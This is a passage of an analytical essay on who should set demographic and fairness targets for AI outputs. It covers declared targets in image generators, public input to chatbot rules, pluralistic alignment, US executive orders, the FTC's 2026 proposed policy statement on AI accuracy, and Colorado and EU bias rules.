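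One response is to make users state the target. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, describe such a system for image generators. A user who wants pictures of doctors can ask for an even spread of skin tones, for the proportions found in a country or in the world, or for proportions of her own. If she chooses real statistics, a language model looks them up and reports its sources and its confidence. In the paper's example for doctors, the model returned 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82.

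The software then writes a separate request for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and divides the pictures among the groups in the stated proportions. A set of 20 pictures would contain 11, 4, 1 and 4 from the respective groups, and a set of five would contain 3, 1, 0 and 1. Rounding therefore removes Black doctors from small sets even though the target includes them.

Because the system records the target, anyone can check the pictures against it. Let qᵢ be the target share of skin-tone group i and pᵢ its share of the pictures. The measure of error is

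Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)².

If the target is a third each of light, medium and dark skin, a set with 70%, 25% and 5% has an error of 0.22, and one with 40%, 35% and 25% has an error of 0.01.

Nizam and Davis tested the system on four older image generators with 36 requests, 30 of which named an occupation. Without a declared target, more than two-thirds of the doctors and chief executives had light skin. Declaring a target moved skin tones in the expected direction, and the error fell when the target was a mix of skin tones. The researchers couldn't calculate the error for targets based on labour statistics, because those statistics record race rather than skin tone, and the researchers decline to guess anyone's race from a picture. For these targets, they report only the direction in which skin tones moved.

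They aim to make the choice of target visible so that others can dispute it, and they don't claim to know the right one. Making the choice visible is a real improvement on a hidden instruction to "be diverse", but the developer still has a lot of influence. In the experiments, the system used worldwide statistics by default where it could find them, and otherwise an even spread over six skin types. Users can also choose the even spread, which is labelled "demographically neutral" although it is as much a target as any other. If a hospital puts the pictures on its website, the patients who see them have had no say in the target.

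### The people affected, the public and the state

Patients, tenants and defendants have a claim to choose the target because they bear the consequences. A defendant may spend months in custody because of a score, while the company that designed it loses nothing. But affected people want different things. In the Los Angeles pension case, equal contributions helped the women at the men's expense. Giving everyone a veto would block every target, so this argument supports at most a right to be heard and to challenge the result.

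To narrow the disagreement, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers align a system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people with a stake in that role. This works well for software with one job. A payroll company that needs imaginary employees and a publisher that needs characters for a children's book don't have to agree about women in general, because their software fills different roles. The proposal works less well for a chatbot, which may do both jobs. Existing roles can also carry unjust standards, as the role of a club waiter once did.

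Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) discusses the wider public's part in choosing the target. Gabriel expects people to keep disagreeing about morality, so he thinks designers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, instead of trying to find the true morality and build it in. He considers three kinds of principles: those people already share for different reasons, those they would choose without knowing their own place in society, and those produced by voting or another method of combining views.

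Not all of these routes help with the 100 stories. People of nearly every outlook would agree that a chatbot shouldn't lie about the 15%, but that doesn't settle what its fiction should show. Someone who didn't know whether she would be a girl looking for a career or a man already in the occupation might reject a model that wrote only about men, but she could still hesitate between 15 women and 50. Voting would produce a number, but the number might depend on the voting method. Suppose 30% of voters want 15 women, 30% want 30 and 40% want 50. The most popular number is 50, the average is 33.5, and 30 would beat either of the others in a head-to-head vote. Someone therefore has to choose the method first, and that person may know which result it will produce.

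*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, about 34 each. The votes revealed two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept statements that had support in both. Roughly half the ideas in the resulting document also appeared in Anthropic's own rules.

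The researchers then trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. So public input needn't make a model less capable. But the organisers still had to merge duplicates and reword statements for training, and the participants couldn't make Anthropic use the result in its products. Requiring support from both groups also excludes the most divisive statements. If one group wants 15 women and the other wants 50, neither number is adopted, and the developer has to decide.

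A state has a stronger claim to choose the target than a panel of 1,000 people, because voters can remove a government, courts can review its decisions, and it can make every company comply. When Congress banned sex discrimination at work, it chose a target that employers had to accept when setting pension contributions, even though women live longer than men on average. The main objection is that a government with the power to decide what chatbots say about disputed subjects can use it to its own advantage, and its successor can then reverse the rules.

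### Keeping more than one answer

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Sorensen, Moore and colleagues describe three kinds of model that avoid settling on one answer. An Overton pluralistic model covers the whole range of reasonable answers in its response. A steerably pluralistic model answers from whichever perspective the user requests, and a distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population would.

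Suppose 60% of a city's residents want to ban cars from its centre, and users ask a chatbot whether the city should. An Overton model gives every user both sides. A steerable model gives shopkeepers' case to users who ask for it. A distributional model tells 60% of users that the city should ban cars and the rest that it shouldn't, which is useful for simulating a survey but a strange way to give advice.

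Each of these requires someone to make a choice. The developer of an Overton model must decide which answers are reasonable, and the developer of a steerable one must decide whether any perspective is off limits. For a distributional target, someone must choose the population. Sorensen and colleagues also suggest that ordinary post-training may reduce distributional pluralism, which fits the finding, described earlier, that post-trained models sample badly from distributions they can state.

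### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

Two developers have published long documents on how their chatbots should behave. The December 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec directs its models to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. Where there are several serious views, the model should describe them fairly and weigh them by the evidence. It should generally argue for one side if a user asks, but it shouldn't push its own agenda on users.

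The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 is similar on most of these points. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally keep its opinions on heated political issues to itself. Anthropic justifies this by comparing Claude to judges, mediators and civil servants, who serve people on all sides. This is close to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' idea of a standard suited to a role. The constitution also warns against false balance. When the evidence on an empirical question is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people won't like it.

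By both documents' standards, a chatbot asked about women's share of the imaginary occupation should answer 15%. If the user asks why the share is so low, it should give the main explanations and the strength of the evidence for each. Neither document specifies what proportion of characters in a story should be women. In both cases the company also decides which questions count as contested, and this can matter more than the rule for answering them.

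The ACLU (2026), an American civil-liberties organisation, compares documents like the Model Spec to an editor's decisions about what to print. On this view, the developer's authority over what its chatbot says includes a constitutional right against government interference.

### Two presidential orders

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It restricts federal agencies to language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" models answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" rules out outputs that favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can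 easily find out about them. The evidence the order cites includes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as Gemini's image generator had done.

A government may specify what it wants in the software it buys, just as a publisher may, so the free-speech objection is weaker here than it would be for a law that bound every customer. The objection still applies because, to keep its federal contracts, a company may adjust the model that everyone uses. The only dogma the order names as an example also comes from one side of American politics, which is an odd way to define neutrality.

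Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 concerns state AI laws. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) lists its main measures, which include a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when federal law overrides state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

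That phrase implies that a model's output is truthful until a state interferes with it. Mondaq's *Truth Isn't A Factory Setting* objects that models are not truthful by default. A model that has learned only to predict text reproduces a mixture of conflicting views. Developers make it more reliable through further training, so its truthfulness on factual questions is partly a result of steering.

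### The FTC's argument

The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026, almost four months after the deadline. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The argument has five steps:

1. AI companies represent, in their advertising and through the kind of product they sell, that their systems aim for the best output possible within technical and financial limits.
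2. Consumers reasonably believe this and rely on the outputs.
3. A company that designs its system to pursue some other objective, and doesn't disclose it, gives consumers something different from what they expect.
4. The difference matters to consumers' decisions, so the company may have deceived them.
5. Compliance with a state law is no defence, and federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the two conflict.

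Some of this has wide support. In their comment, the State Attorneys General (2026) agree that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements. The FDD, a national-security think tank, also treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer-protection issue in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026).

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) gives the most detailed criticism of the legal reasoning. For the first step, the FTC relies partly on slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket". Sayyed replies that the FTC's policy since 1983 has been to treat such language as puffery, exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take literally. Sayyed argues that if the FTC thinks consumers take a specific promise from such slogans, it should produce surveys or similar evidence about each company.

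To support the second step, the FTC cites a report that over 90% of users accept AI outputs without checking them. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) responds by citing surveys in which many Americans say they distrust AI. Both findings could be true, since a person can distrust a chatbot and still use its recipe without checking it. Sayyed makes the more important point that relying on an answer doesn't show what someone believes about the goals of the model's training. People who accept a chatbot's answers may expect it to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

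The FTC accepts that AI systems pursue several objectives at once and that consumers often expect this, so the third step needs a test for which undisclosed objectives break the promise. The FTC offers examples, such as a company that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts, but it admits in a footnote that the exact line around bias may be hard to draw. Sayyed adds that the FTC's main evidence that companies distort facts in this way is a single news story about one Anthropic employee's remarks.

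### Hallucinations, refusals and disclosure

According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC does not treat hallucinations (false statements that chatbots make because of technical limits) as deceptive in themselves, but a company that misstates how often they occur may still break the law. The distinction makes sense because a company that tries to be accurate and fails has kept its promise to try.

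Kalai and colleagues argue that models hallucinate partly because common tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests is making a design choice that increases false statements. The choice isn't ideological, but it puts a test score ahead of the user's interest in the truth, and the company may never mention it.

The FTC also exempts refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect, and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Sayyed thinks these exemptions may be good policy but don't follow from the theory. Formally, a user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal doesn't get what she asked for, and neither does a user whose answer reflects an undisclosed aim of equity. The FTC could reply that consumers expect the refusal but not the aim, but it would need evidence for that.

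A company can avoid deception by telling users that its system has priorities they wouldn't otherwise expect. According to the National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), a line in the terms of service is not enough. The notice has to dispel the idea that the system aims to give the best possible answer, and it must be more prominent the further the system departs from what people expect.

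Moriarty points out that the FTC's legal analysis covers what companies claim about their models, and doesn't make a model's political statements unlawful in themselves. In principle, then, developers may choose their own target, even a "woke" one, provided that they don't lead people to expect something else. In practice, the implied promise in the first step is so broad that a company that says nothing has already promised neutrality. Moriarty notes that the FTC itself once refused to treat pure silence as deception, because the concept of deception would then have almost no limits.

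Disclosure also undermines the fifth step. If a company can obey a state law and tell its users that it has done so, the state isn't forcing it to deceive anyone. Sayyed concludes that the claimed conflict between state and federal law fails on the FTC's own logic, and that courts would in any case give little weight to a non-binding agency statement on the question.

### Which Colorado law?

The FTC names only one state law, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original Act aimed to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued to stop the Act in April 2026, the Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it. In May, Colorado's legislature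 replaced the Act with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The FTC's statement criticizes both versions of Colorado's Act. Its summary, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), refers to the "recently revised" Act as a possible reason for steering. In a footnote, the FTC accepts that Colorado "materially revised" the law but says the new version "poses many of the same concerns". Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes the FTC's objections to each version. The FTC says the repealed law would have created a broad duty to avoid output that might lead to unequal effects on different groups. It objects to the revised law because developers can be liable for discriminatory outcomes, and may therefore "suppress accuracy" for the sake of "so-called 'equity'"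 and hide that they are doing so.

Both objections read the law too broadly. Zweifel-Keegan points out that the original duty applied only where an AI system was a substantial factor in an important decision, such as whether to hire someone, so it wouldn't have covered most chatbot answers. Moriarty reads the revised law as defining discrimination by existing federal and state civil-rights law.

A law about decisions also needn't change any prediction, since a lender worried about liability can change her cut-off instead. The FTC's worry is more plausible for a company that sells only scores and can't control how customers use them, since altering the scores may be its easiest protection. But the worry rests on a prediction about how companies will behave, and the Lawyers' Committee points out that the FTC cites no case in which complying with such a law deceived a consumer.

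### Whether correcting bias costs accuracy

The FTC writes as if equity necessarily reduces accuracy. Civil-rights groups reply that bias often makes outputs less accurate, so correcting it can improve accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of ignoring more than a decade of work on evaluating AI systems. The Lawyers' Committee argues that, under the FTC's theory, a company could be guilty of deception if it fixed a screening tool that approves white tenants but rejects similar Black ones.

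If "similar" means equally likely to pay rent, the civil-rights groups are right about this case, because the tool was making mistakes about the Black applicants and the correction removes those mistakes. The repair of the hospital tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is a documented example of such a correction.

The ACLU's example is less clear. It describes a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, whatever their qualifications. If LinkedIn wanted to find qualified people, the algorithm was inaccurate and correcting it made it more accurate. If LinkedIn wanted to predict who would apply, the algorithm may have been accurate already, and the correction changed the target. The new target may well be better, but accuracy can't justify the change unless one has already decided what the algorithm should predict.

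The FTC's worry is also justified in some cases. Wang and colleagues used debiasing prompts to show that an instruction to be fair can produce a false answer, though they didn't show that any company deceives its customers. A rule that forbids employers from using sex to set pension contributions also gives up some accuracy about costs for equal treatment, and its defenders should acknowledge this.

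The ACLU also has an argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. Discrimination in hiring or housing is conduct, which the state may regulate without making anyone say something false. The FTC accepts that consumers don't expect output that the First Amendment clearly leaves unprotected. The ACLU infers that they don't expect unlawful discrimination either, so a company that avoids it hasn't disappointed them. This reply is strong when a model makes or shapes a decision, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that gives a false statistic to avoid offence.

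### Whether government should judge truth

Groups that usually distrust regulation objected too. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional “Ideological Bias” Proposal* (2026) warns against a "Federal Truth Commission". The foundation fears that the FTC could sue a company for praising its model's answers if the government later found those answers poorly supported. This is less likely under Moriarty's reading, in which only claims about the model matter. But to prove that a company had suppressed accuracy, the FTC would have to show what an accurate answer would have been, so on a disputed subject it would still be judging the answer itself.

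*Public Comment re*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that some state AI laws threaten free speech, but it asks the FTC to restrain itself for the same reason. The ACLU draws a similar conclusion from the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which held that the government may not rebalance private speech to improve the range of views available. The ACLU also doubts that requiring disclosures would be lawful, because courts have struck down laws that made companies state their views on heated political topics. Sayyed notes that the Court hasn't decided whether training a model counts as protected speech, and one justice has described a closely related question about AI as open.

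EFF, a digital-rights group, sees the proposal as an extension of the order on federal purchasing and accuses the FTC of intimidating developers. The suspicion is understandable, because the FTC's examples of hidden ideology all have the same political leaning. Sayyed suggests a neutral rule, under which any undisclosed objective is actionable if it makes an important difference and evidence shows that consumers expected something else. That rule would also cover a chatbot with a hidden conservative aim, or one that secretly favoured advertisers' products.

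The International Center for Law & Economics would rely more on competition, because systems that repeatedly give false answers will lose customers. Competition should work for errors that people can notice, such as a wrong address, but it can't do much about the 100 stories, because each user sees only one of them.

The comment period closed on 31 July 2026, and the FTC had not finalized the statement by early September. Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC intends to enforce existing law.

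### European duties to look for bias

Under Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or assessing credit, will have to examine their data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law forbids. They will also have to take suitable steps to prevent or reduce these biases. The Act allows them, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find the biases.

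Part of the duty is descriptive. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A bank with little useful information about a minority would have to address that gap, which should improve its predictions.

The rest is normative, because accurate data can also lead to forbidden discrimination, as with insurance priced by sex. A developer who finds such a pattern must address it, although the Act doesn't specify what proportion of loans or jobs each group should receive. The American order treats a change to a model's output as a likely departure from the truth, while the European rule treats an unexamined dataset as a likely source of harm. A company selling the same hiring tool in both places could satisfy both by correcting wrong predictions, changing decisions where the law requires it,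 and telling customers which it has done.

Article 10 would not settle the 100 stories, since a story generator isn't normally a high-risk system.

### When the request leaves the target open

The FTC's idea of accuracy is clear enough for factual questions. If a user asks what share of the workers in the imaginary occupation are women, and the developer has made the chatbot say 50%, the answer is false. The idea is harder to apply if she asks for a story about one of these workers and the developer has quietly aimed for 50 in 100 such stories to be about women, because it isn't obvious which accurate output the developer has suppressed.

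Zweifel-Keegan suggests two possible meanings for accuracy in the FTC's framework. A model might be accurate if it reflects its training data faithfully, even when the data are skewed, or if its training data reflect reality. With the earlier figures for the texts and the workforce, the first reading gives five women in 100 stories and the second gives 15. Consumers can't want the first on factual matters, since a faithful copy of the texts would include their mistakes. In its formal comment, EFF (2026) stresses that language models represent patterns in language, and that their training texts contain only some of the ways people use it.

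The second reading suits factual questions but not requests for fiction. The FTC itself says that truth and accuracy are implicit objectives "in many cases", and that a user may ask for output that puts entertainment first, as someone requesting fiction presumably does. Sayyed makes the same point about marriage advice and persuasive essays, where many answers are defensible and no fact determines the best one.

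The FTC could answer that the developer deceives users by hiding its objective, whatever the accurate number would have been. This is a better argument, but it depends on what users expect when they ask for a story instead of on accuracy. They might expect the workforce's proportions, an even mix, or nothing in particular, and the FTC has no evidence of what they expect. The argument would also apply to objectives other than equity. A developer who lowers the temperature to get better prose, and so reduces the number of women from 15 to three, has also let an undisclosed objective change who appears in the stories. The FTC holds that a company's motive doesn't affect whether it has deceived people, so it would have to treat the two developers alike.

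If users do turn out to care, a useful disclosure would be short, such as "Unless you tell us otherwise, about half of our characters are women." This states a fact about the product without requiring the company to call its choice ideology, and anyone can test it by asking for 100 stories. A company that advertised characters "as varied as the real workforce" and then aimed for 50 percent women would be in a much worse position, because it would have told customers one target and used another.
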